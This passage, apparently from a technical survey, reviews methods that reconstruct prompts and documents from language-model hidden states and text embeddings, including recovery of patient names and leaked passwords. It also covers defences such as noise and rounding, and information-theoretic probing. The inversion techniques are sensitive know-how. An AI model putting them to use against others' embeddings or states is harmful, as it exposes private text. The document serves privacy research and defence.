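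Dong and colleagues suggest that deep layers contain less information about the input text, but the table gives a reason to doubt this. F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, yet the model computes the layer-24 states from the layer-16 states, so layer 24 can't contain more information about the prompt than layer 16. The optimisation must be failing to recover some of the information at layer 16. SipIt's perfect score on GPT-2's last layer also suggests that deep layers can retain the input text, although GPT-2 is a much smaller model.

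The approach can recover most of a long prompt, but it recovered none of the long Llama-3 prompts exactly. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token account of a patient's symptoms and history with an F1 of 86.88. With better settings, the F1 averaged 96.7 over the 25 longest prompts in the same medical collection.

Dong and colleagues pick the token whose embedding is closest to the recovered vector, without running the alternatives through the model. In one case, the reconstruction had "boyfriend" where the original had "friend", whose embedding was the third closest. Running just the top three candidates through the model, given the right prefix, should have exposed the mistake. This suggests combining the two approaches, with a joint search to propose a short list of tokens for each position and a SipIt-style check to choose from it.

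Results also vary between models, and nobody has established why. The same optimisation exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one collection of coding tasks from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming, compared with 12.9% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5. Dong and colleagues suspect that extra constants in Qwen's attention make its states easier to invert than Llama's, but they didn't test this by training models with and without the constants. The constants also can't explain the gap between the two Qwen models if both have them.

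### Without the exact weights

An observer who can't run the model can't test candidates. But many private models are modified versions of public ones, and Dong and colleagues found that hidden states usually reveal which public model a private one came from. They then trained the public model to imitate the private one's states and ran their search on that model.

This worked poorly, with a best F1 of about 43 for a version of Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical text and about 31 for Llama-3.1. With the right weights, the same type of search reached 97.9 on the same collection of mental-health questions. A difference in weights acts like noise in the states, and here the noise was evidently too large.

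An alternative method doesn't require access to the model's weights. The observer submits their own texts to the model, collects the hidden states, and trains a translation model, T5, to turn states back into text. On short instructions similar to its training data, the translator recovered 61.4% exactly, with an F1 of 96.9. On longer prompts from other collections, exact match fell to 13% and then to zero. When a prompt contained a database table unlike anything in the translator's training data, the output was mostly a placeholder for unknown tokens.

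Optimisation leaves stray tokens in the text, often from other languages. The translator produces fluent text but can leave out whole sentences, which a reader might not notice.

### Four attempted defences

Dong and colleagues tested the translator against four ways of disturbing the hidden states at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, to measure how much each one damaged the model.

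Storing the model's weights in 8 or 4 bits barely affected the reconstructions. With dropout, which sets a random share of the entries in each state to zero, the model failed before the reconstructions did. When 70% of entries were set to zero, MMLU accuracy was close to guessing, while the reconstructions still had a similarity score above 70 out of 100. Adding noise to the input embeddings stopped the translator only at levels that also reduced the model to guessing. At a tenth to a fifth of that noise, MMLU accuracy was already below 40%, but the reconstructions were almost unchanged.

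The fourth defence added random noise to the hidden states, using a method from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what can be learned about individuals from data. As Dong and colleagues reduced the noise, reconstructions improved before the model became useful again.

The similarity score overstates how much of the text is recovered, so simple noise may be a better tradeoff than these results suggest. The score compares the general meaning of two texts, and even poor reconstructions do well on it. In another experiment by Dong and colleagues, reconstructed coding prompts had a similarity of about 75 but a token F1 of only 28.5. A score above 70 under heavy dropout may therefore mean that the observer learns little beyond the topic.

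Noise is much more effective against methods that rely on a close match, because it leaves no exact match for them to find. A trained model can instead learn what disturbed states look like. Dong and colleagues' own optimisation recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of differential-privacy noise they tested. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) reports a similar pattern for ObfusLM, a defence that scrambles the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of similar tokens. On medical questions sent to a Llama-3 model, Dong and colleagues' optimisation recovered 21.6% of tokens, the type of classifier that Kugler and colleagues had used on BERT recovered 45.7%, and *DeepInvert*'s own trained method recovered 80.4%.

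### Why encoders resist this method

In an encoder such as BERT, the state at the first position depends on every later token. Suppose each state in the toy model also included half the embedding of the next token. If the first token were b, the first state would be (4, 0), (6, 0) or (4, 1.5), depending on whether the next token was a, b or c. The observer couldn't confirm b without also guessing the next token, and in a real encoder they would have to guess the rest of the text.

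That brings back the search over whole texts. Kugler and colleagues calculated that BERT's vocabulary allows about 1.8 × 10⁶⁷ different 15-token sequences. Their classifier avoids that search because it identifies each token directly from its state, in any order. Dong and colleagues adjust all positions at once, which doesn't depend on the order either, and earlier researchers had used that kind of optimisation on BERT-type models. Encoders still lack SipIt's guarantee, and Słowikowski and Majewski list inverting encoders as an open question.

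## How much text can be recovered from a single vector?

SipIt works through a prompt one position at a time, so it needs the hidden state at every position. An observer with only one vector for a whole text can't use this method and has to rely on whatever that vector preserves about all the words together.

The most common vector of this kind is the sentence embedding that a search system computes for each document. A company that rents a search database may send only the embeddings and keep the documents to itself. This protects the documents' wording only if nobody can recover it from the embeddings.

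A single vector has more than enough capacity to store a short text. GTR-base, an open embedding model used in many of these experiments, produces a vector of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 12,288 bits, while specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes only about 480. But embedding models aren't trained to store their input word for word, so only experiments can show how much of the text can be recovered.

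### From sets of words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the words of a text, but not their order. In the black-box version, they embedded many texts of their own and trained a model to predict which words each text contained. The simplest model predicted separately whether each word in the vocabulary was present. A better one predicted words one at a time, taking into account those it had already predicted.

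With access to the embedding model's weights, they could also work backwards. They trained a linear map M to turn the embedding e into an estimate of the average of the text's word vectors. They then looked for a few words whose vectors add up to that estimate, by choosing weights z, none of them negative, to minimise

‖Vᵀz − M(e)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Here V contains the vector of every word in the vocabulary, and z has one weight per word. A short text uses very few of these words, so the second term penalises the total weight to push most weights to zero.

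These methods reached F1 scores of 0.5 to 0.7 on popular sentence embeddings. But "The lawyer questioned the judge" and "The judge questioned the lawyer" contain the same words, so even a perfect score wouldn't show who questioned whom.

Li, Xu and Song (2023) produced whole sentences instead. They gave a GPT-2-style decoder the embedding in place of its first token, then trained the decoder to write the original sentence, predicting each word from the embedding and the words before it. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* and got almost the same results. Across five embedding models, F1 was 53 to 63 out of 100 on short chat sentences and 32 to 36 on sentences from Wikipedia.

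In the repeat, the older method of picking words one at a time had a slightly higher F1 than the decoder on the Wikipedia sentences, at 35 to 39. But it recovered only 2% to 3% of the named entities, compared with 12% to 17% for the decoder. Much of its score evidently came from common words, which reveal little about the text.

### Guess, embed and correct

The decoder of Li and colleagues writes its sentence once and never checks it. Vec2Text, the method of Morris and colleagues, makes use of the observer's ability to submit any text to the embedding model φ and see the resulting vector. Given a target embedding e, it works as follows:

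1. A first model writes a guess x⁽⁰⁾ from e alone.
2. The observer submits the guess to the embedding model and gets back its vector, ê⁽⁰⁾ = φ(x⁽⁰⁾).
3. A second model, the corrector, takes in e, ê⁽⁰⁾, the difference e − ê⁽⁰⁾ and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess x⁽¹⁾.
4. The observer embeds the new guess and runs the corrector again, for up to 50 rounds.

As a conditional distribution, one round is

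p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e) = Σ p(x⁽ᵗ⁾ | e) · p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, ê⁽ᵗ⁾).

The sum runs over every possible previous guess, which is far too many to compute, so beam search approximates it by keeping only a few. With a beam of width b, each of the b current guesses leads to b corrections, and the observer embeds all b² corrections and keeps the b closest to e. At a width of 8, the largest that Morris and colleagues tried, each round requires up to 64 embeddings.

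One of their examples is a sentence about the German painter and glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess got his name right but his date and place of birth wrong. The third guess was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

Morris and colleagues trained the two models for GTR-base on five million Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. They trained others for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on passages from the web.

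| Embedding model | Average length | Search | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | First guess only | 31.9 | 0% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 corrections, beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 50 corrections, beam search | 83.4 | 60.9% |
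| OpenAI ada-002 | 81 tokens | 50 corrections, beam search | 55.0 | 8.0% |

Exact recovery depends mostly on re-embedding the guesses. In a separate test without beam search, 50 rounds recovered 52.0% of passages exactly, while a corrector that wasn't given the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2%. The first guess has little effect, since 20 rounds recovered 50.0% when starting from random tokens and 51.6% when starting from the trained model's guess.

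Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers the last-token states of decoders, and GTR-base is an encoder, so the theorem does not rule out two texts sharing an embedding. Morris and colleagues found no sign that this was a problem. Very few of their reconstructions had an embedding close to the target but wording far from the original.

The last row of the table comes from a version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. Its score is low, but a longer text has more chances for a mistake, and token F1 was still 84 out of 100. Lack of room in the vector can't explain the low score, because 81 tokens take well under 2,000 bits and ada-002 produces 1,536 numbers.

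Scores also fell on unfamiliar kinds of text. Vec2Text exactly recovered 66% of short questions from Quora, but on 128-token news passages it scored 14.5 BLEU and 51.5 F1.

Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on more sensitive text, notes from a hospital database. The patients' names had been removed, and other researchers had put invented ones in their place. Morris and colleagues cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but got 89% of the full names right. In one note about an infant on a breathing tube, the reconstruction kept the medical facts and the first name but garbled the surname. The exact-match rate can therefore greatly understate what an observer learns about a patient.

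### Repeating the experiment

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, tested the models that Morris and colleagues released. They exactly recovered 94.0% of 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base and 8.1% of the 81-token passages. Since they didn't train new models, this confirms the measurements more than the training method.

Results on other kinds of text were less consistent. BLEU on the Quora questions was 95.1, almost the same as before, but it fell from 80.7 to 57.7 on tweets and from 22.8 to 8.6 on biomedical text. On claims about climate change, it rose from 44.9 to 54.8. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used versions of the models that were never released. Some of those tests also had as few as 90 texts.

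They also found that the models' accuracy depends heavily on text length. Morris and colleagues had released only the long-text version for ada-002, and it recovered 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 60.9% for the unreleased short-text version. Both released models did best on texts about as long as the longest ones in their training data. A low score on short texts can therefore come from a mismatch with the training length, even when the embedding preserves the wording.

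Passwords are a harder test because an inverter can't rely on grammar or meaning to fill gaps. Seputis and colleagues took 3,000 passwords from a leaked collection, embedded them and ran Vec2Text without extra training. For ada-002, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. For GTR-base, it recovered none, possibly because that version of Vec2Text had been trained only on 32-token passages, while the easy passwords averaged 3.5 tokens.

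The 4% doesn't measure how well random strings can be recovered, because Seputis and colleagues don't report them separately from other hard passwords. Of the two hard passwords printed in the paper, one looks random, but the other is readable words followed by a digit. Still, the trend is the opposite of what Słowikowski and Majewski expected for the full set of states, where they thought random passwords might be easier to recover than ordinary prose. Słowikowski and Majewski's search compares states and doesn't need the text to be plausible, whereas Vec2Text generates the text with a language model.

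### Noise and rounding

Morris and colleagues also tried to block their own method by adding random noise to the embeddings:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε,

where each entry of ε comes from a standard normal distribution. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues saw the same trend on five collections. They then rounded each number in the embeddings to 8 bits instead. On a collection of arguments, BLEU dropped from 59.1 to 19.0 and search quality didn't change.

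An embedding may still contain the text's wording, as well as its meaning, after noise or rounding. Vec2Text was trained only on clean embeddings, and both papers acknowledge that an inverter trained on altered ones might do better. A GTR-base embedding rounded to 8 bits per dimension still has 6,144 bits, more than twelve times what a 32-token passage needs.

The size of the drop is also puzzling. If an embedding has length 1 and its largest entry is 0.2, rounding to 8 bits typically changes an entry by about 0.0005. In the original noise test, noise about twice as large seems to have lowered BLEU by only 10%. (Morris and colleagues give that noise level as 0.1, but their table shows search failing completely at 0.1, so they probably meant 0.001.) Seputis and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

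Later inverters give more reason for caution about relying on noise to protect embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a version of Vec2Text for noisy embeddings. It first trains a network to clean the vectors, then trains the inverter and corrector on the cleaned ones. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that its method, ZSInvert, keeps working under random noise unless there is enough noise to degrade search as well.

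### Newer commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes (November 2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text from scratch for GTR-base and two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each trained version on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters from each of five categories. The table shows how many texts Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

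| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that the newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and no beam search, and even GTR-base, the embedding model used for the 92% result, scored at most 14.8% in their tests. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on much shorter ones, the same mismatch that hurt the released ada-002 model. A more thorough search would probably recover more text.

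The ranking of the three models is also uncertain. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once. The first-guess model they chose for OpenAI was trained for 136,772 steps, four times as many as the one for GTR-base, so some of OpenAI's apparent weakness could come from a better-trained inverter. They also note that the models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the larger number of entries in OpenAI's vectors.

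The health-related texts were instructions that contained words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", and none came from patient records. Many such questions follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of…", which makes them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often an inverter would succeed with no embedding or with the wrong one, so we don't know how much the patterns helped. But an exact match also requires the name of the disease, which isn't part of the pattern.

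### Inverters that need few examples

Vec2Text needs millions of texts embedded by the target model and about two days of training. Elaasar and Lopes used roughly 770 GPU-hours for three models. Several newer methods avoid most of this data collection and training.

*ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator on the observer's own embedding model, using public data. It then learns a linear map from the target model's vectors to the observer's, and the generator turns the mapped vectors into text. A linear map is much easier to learn than an inverter. If an exact linear map related the two models' vectors and each vector had 768 entries, 768 suitable examples would determine the map, because each example gives one equation per output entry. Real models' vectors are related only approximately in this way, but *ALGEN* reports that the alignment loses little.

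ZSInvert needs no training for a particular embedding model. A general language model generates candidate texts, the observer embeds them to find the closest matches to the target, and a corrector that works for any embedding model refines the result. It recovers the meaning of the text better than the exact words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a related method, Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues, 2026), which learns a linear map between two models during the search.

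All of these methods assume that the observer can submit texts to the target model. That is realistic for a public model or a paid service, but not for a private model. The vec2vec method in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) drops this assumption. It learns to translate vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any examples of the same text encoded by both. It trains the translation so that translating a vector to the other model and back returns the original, and so that translated vectors are statistically similar to real ones. The observer can then apply an inverter for the known model to the translated vectors.

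| Method | Examples from the target model | Can the observer query the target model? |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions of texts with their vectors | Yes, in every round |
| ALGEN | A small number of vectors to align | Yes |
| ZSInvert | None | Yes, during the search |
| Zero2Text | None | Yes, during the search |
| vec2vec | A collection of vectors, without their texts | Not needed |

### A decoder's last-token state

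Text is easier to recover from sentence embeddings because their training makes distance between vectors reflect similarity between texts. A decoder's last-token state instead helps predict the next token. In exact arithmetic, that state almost surely corresponds to only one prompt, but there is no known efficient way to find that prompt exactly.

Approximate recovery works to some extent. In Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues use 640,000 Wikipedia passages to train a small network, the adapter, to convert one last-token state into several vectors. A second, frozen language model takes these vectors as input, as it would token embeddings, and generates the text.

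The share of words recovered from 16-token passages varied with the model that produced the state. ROUGE-1, which like token F1 counts shared words in any order, was 0.64 for Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on states paired with unrelated texts, the results got much worse, so the second model wasn't just generating plausible sentences.

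Here too, recovery gets worse as the text gets longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 was about 0.60 at 8 tokens and 0.36 at 64. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens. Some of that 0.30 may come from words such as "the" and "of", which almost any two English passages share. The topic was recovered much better, with a score of at least 0.68 out of 1 even for the longest passages.

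Zhao and colleagues also trained Vec2Text on last-token states. Fifty rounds of correction, which had greatly improved recovery from sentence embeddings, did not help. On Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens run through Mistral-7B, token F1 was 0.31 with or without correction, while Rep2Text reached 0.42. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a last-token state gives the corrector less useful feedback than a sentence embedding does. This seems plausible, since a guess could share most of the prompt's words and still have a last-token state far from the prompt's if the model predicted a different next word.

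Rep2Text's training data had no summaries of medical cases, but it got an F1 of 0.26 on them, twice that of Vec2Text. Its output kept some of the clinical context but included invented details, such as an implausible body mass index. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Rep2Text generated its text with a 14-billion-parameter model and Vec2Text uses a far smaller one.

An observer with the model's weights can check any complete guess, so a nearly correct reconstruction is very useful. If 15 of 16 tokens are right and in place, trying every token of Llama-3.1's vocabulary in every position takes about two million runs of the model. With two wrong tokens, it takes about two trillion. With eight wrong, which is closer to what Rep2Text achieves, there are around 10⁴⁵ candidates.

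### Prompts from one 2,048-number state

In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues reported in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* that they had recovered prompts from a single state of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, running on a small local computer. They worked from an estimate of the state's 2,048 numbers that contained errors. Their inverter resembles the first stage of Vec2Text. A small network expands the state into 48 vectors, and a language model turns these into a prompt. They trained the inverter on 2.68 million prompts, using the public copy of the model to get the states.

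The test prompts asked the model to say "hello" followed by a keyword, such as "pregnancy" or "influenza", and nothing else. This wording never appeared in the training data. Over 1,024 prompts, the reconstructions averaged 0.82 in similarity of meaning to the originals, and 88.7% contained the right keyword. For "coping", the reconstruction was "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words", which keeps the instruction but almost none of the original wording. Some failures were close, such as "influen" for "influenza", while others changed the word, such as "sleep" for "sadness".

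The 88.7% is weaker evidence about prompts than it looks. Alhalawani and colleagues used the state from which the model was about to produce the keyword as its next token. Any state that predicts a word correctly has to make that word easy to read off, whether or not it preserves anything else. All the test prompts also followed the same template, so the inverter needed to recognise only one instruction. A better test would vary the instructions and look for a name or a diagnosis that the model wasn't about to repeat.

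Their own measurements show that the coming word affects the state most, but the way the user phrased the request affects it too. They compared the model's states for 50 keywords in 17 templates. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 between states that shared only the keyword, 0.71 between states that shared only the template, and 0.60 between states that shared neither.

### What a vector can hold

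A single vector can hold a long text, even though recovery of long prompts is poor. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a language model and put one adjustable vector at the start of its input. For a given text, they used gradient descent to change that vector until the model could generate the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

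Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying 1,568 tokens from its vocabulary takes about 26,600 bits, so even this result doesn't use the vector's full capacity. For ordinary text, the vector needs to hold less than that, because the model can predict much of the text without help. Kuratov and colleagues found that the text's unpredictability, rather than its number of tokens, limits how much can be recovered.

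Rep2Text recovered only about half the words of a 16-token passage from a state of the same model, also with 4,096 entries. Kuratov and colleagues tuned their vector to make one particular model reproduce one particular text, and could use any values that worked. Llama, by contrast, computes a last-token state in a single pass, with weights trained to predict the next token. The states of two long prompts can differ just enough to be told apart using exact values, even when a model could not reproduce either prompt from its state.

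## If all the information is there, what does a probe tell us?

Researchers often use probes to find out what a model represents. If a probe can predict some property of the text from the hidden states, such as a word's part of speech, they conclude that the states encode the property. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because if every prompt has its own last-token state, that state determines everything the prompt determines.

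This holds only for states that can depend on the relevant text. In a decoder, a probe for the fifth word in the state at the second may fail because the information is missing. For last-token states the argument works, at least in exact arithmetic, but it also makes successful probes harder to interpret. In any injective model, a perfect probe would find every property that the text determines, so we would learn nothing about the particular model from its success.

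### As much information as the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached this conclusion about BERT five years before the injectivity theorem. They measured information in bits. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T before anyone looks at the text or the states. For example, it is 1 bit if a word is equally likely to be an adjective or a verb. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known, and the difference is the mutual information:

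I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that for any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

No calculation on a vector can add information about T that the vector lacked.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never produces the same hidden state twice, whatever the sentence or position. Some function BERT⁻¹ then takes the states back to the sentence S, even if nobody knows how to compute it. Applying the inequality twice gives

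I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it are equal. BERT's states therefore contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we can use a perfect probe to learn about language, such as how much a word's part of speech depends on its context, but not about BERT.

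*InvBERT* supports the assumption with a counting argument. Sentences can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many possible vectors to number, so the probability that two sentences share a vector should be zero. That would be true if BERT drew each vector independently at random, but BERT computes its vectors from the text. In the earlier two-token model, the plain sum of embeddings also has far more possible vectors than prompts, yet it gives "ab" and "ba" the same vector. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues supplies the missing proof for decoders. For encoders such as BERT, uniqueness is still an assumption, though the near-perfect recovery in *InvBERT* makes it plausible.

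The argument also affects the choice of probe. A probe's average error in bits can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest error gives the best estimate. Many researchers prefer simple probes because they worry that a complex one will learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues reply that if the goal is to measure mutual information, there is no difference between learning the task and revealing what the model has learned.

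They then estimated how much BERT's states reveal about part of speech in eleven languages, and compared them with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's states and 0.39 with fastText. In Basque, it fell to 0.36 with BERT's states and 0.29 with fastText, so BERT's states seemed to contain less information than a fixed vector for each word.

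If BERT's states are unique, they must contain at least as much information as fastText vectors, because anyone could in principle work out the word from its state and look up its fastText vector. Yet BERT came out ahead in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such results to the difficulty of learning to identify the word from its state when data is limited. They concluded that the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, meaning how easily a probe can get at the information, but they didn't offer one.

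### Information that a particular probe can use

Xu and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a measure of this kind, called usable information, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied it to probes in *Conditional probing*. They object that mutual information ignores the work needed to extract anything. If someone gives every sentence its own serial number, the number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's states do, but nobody can use it without the list that matches numbers to sentences.

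Usable information depends on a chosen family of probes, V, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the average error of its best member:

H_V(Y | R) = the minimum, over probes f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | r),

where f(y | r) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer y when it sees the state r. (Strictly, this is a limit that the probes may only approach.) The usable information is

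I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R),

where H_V(Y) is the error of the best probe that can't see the state. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

Suppose a model reads prompts of two tokens, each either a or b, and its state is (x₁, x₂), where xᵢ is +1 if token i is a and −1 if it is b. The four prompts have four different states, so the model is injective. A probe has to predict whether the two tokens are the same, and all four prompts are equally likely.

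A linear probe computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and turns it into a probability. The prompts with matching tokens, "aa" and "bb", have the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Any weights that raise the score of one lower the score of the other by the same amount, and the same is true of "ab" and "ba". The best linear probe therefore sets both weights to zero and outputs 50% for every prompt, so the state contains no information that a linear probe can use.

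A probe that can multiply the entries does much better. The product x₁x₂ is 1 when the tokens match and −1 when they don't, so this probe can use the full bit. If the model's next layer computes the product and stores it as a third entry, a linear probe can use the full bit too.

| Hidden state | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a probe that can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
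| (x₁, x₂) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra layer tells an observer nothing new about the prompt, but it makes one property much easier to read. That is the kind of difference a probe can detect. Its score shows how much of a property one type of reader can get from a state, and comparing layers shows where the model has done work that helps such a reader. (Accuracy can blur the picture. A straight line can put three of the four prompts on the correct side, so a linear probe could score 75% on the first state, even though it has no usable information in bits.)

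Linear probes are a natural choice because attention also reads normalised hidden states through linear maps. If a linear probe can recover a property, a later layer could probably extract it in one step, but a probe can't show whether any later layer does.

The definition also assumes that the best probe in the family has been found, but finding it takes training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead measures what a probe can extract after learning from a given number of examples. This measure can be negative, because a probe trained on few examples may overfit and do worse with the state than without it. This happened with BERT's large vectors when data was very scarce. As the data grows, the measure approaches usable information for that family of probes.

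Kugler and colleagues' classifiers for BERT likewise improved greatly with more training text. A probe's failure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of probe and the number of training examples.

### What does the context add?

Researchers often compare a probe on hidden states with a probe on the word alone, and take the difference in scores as the model's contribution. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. The word "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". Suppose a hidden state recorded the part of speech only for ambiguous words like this. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on the hidden state would score worse than a probe on the word alone, even though the hidden state contains exactly the information the word lacks.

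Conditional probing corrects for this by giving the word's vector B to both probes:

score with (B, hidden state) − score with (B, zeros).

The hidden state now gets credit only for what it adds, and no penalty for what it leaves out.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, an earlier language model with two contextual layers, and on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that has twelve. The part-of-speech information in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second with the usual comparison, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing.

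In RoBERTa, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information contributed by context lasts much deeper into the model, and that the fading mostly affects information the word itself already supplies. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusion. So at least some of the apparent loss in the later layers came from the choice of comparison.

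### The compression that was really clustering

A similar confusion arose in research on why neural networks generalise to new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) estimated the mutual information between a network's input X and the state T of each layer. They reported that this information fell during most of training, and proposed that networks generalise because they discard irrelevant details of the input.

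Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that in such a network this quantity can't fall. The network involves no randomness once it is trained, and its activation function is strictly increasing. For all weights outside a set of measure zero, different inputs in the dataset therefore have different states, and

I(X; T) = H(X),

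whatever the weights are. The dataset had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was 12 bits throughout. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the value is infinite throughout.

The fall came from the estimation method. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal. Suppose one neuron gives four inputs the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 early in training. With bins of width 0.25, each value falls in its own bin and the estimate is 2 bits. Later the values are 0.05, 0.06, 0.94 and 0.95, which fill only two bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the four values still differ, and with bins of width 0.001 the estimate would have stayed at 2 bits.

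The bins had detected clustering, in which inputs of the same class move closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron so that the true mutual information could change. It then depends on how many groups of states an observer can tell apart despite the noise, much as the margin determines how much noise SipIt tolerates. In these noisy networks, the information sometimes fell during training, and its changes tracked the clustering.

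*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 such studies. Five found no compression and nine had mixed results. Estimators differ in how they respond to the spacing of the states, so their results aren't directly comparable. Geiger concluded that most of the reported compression was compatible with states shrinking or clustering, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation was stronger than the evidence for one.

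Even with noise, clustering isn't a reliable sign of lost information. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared about 500 trained models, including transformers. They measured clustering as the ratio of the spread within each class to the distance between classes, so a lower ratio means tighter clusters. Models with tighter clusters usually kept more information about their inputs. In networks that learned their own noise level, the rank correlation between this ratio and the information kept was −0.75 on the training data. With a fixed type of noise it was −0.46, and under some training settings it became positive.

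Distance matters only relative to noise. Adilova and colleagues show in a toy model that information can be low because the clusters are tight or because the noise is strong. They caution that their results depend on the estimators they used.

### An algorithm for any network

A probe can't show whether a model uses a property, so some researchers change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output. One of their test sentences is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A possible hypothesis is that the model computes whether the giver was named first or second, stores that position, and then outputs the other person's name. To test this, a researcher could replace the stored position with the one from a sentence where the giver was named first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now output "Kristi".

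To find where the model stores the answer, the researcher first trains an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with those from the other sentence, use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into a hidden state, and let the model continue. Training adjusts φ so that the model's outputs match the hypothesis as often as possible. If they match on nearly all test examples, researchers usually conclude that the model implements the hypothesised algorithm.

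Alignment maps are usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists for every algorithm that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs have different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
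- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A hidden state identifies its input, so φ can compute each value the algorithm stores and give it its own coordinate. The rest of the information about the input goes into the other coordinates. Some hidden state leads to the output that the algorithm prescribes after a swap, and φ⁻¹ can be built to return such a state. This makes the alignment perfect, but the map itself is carrying out the algorithm.

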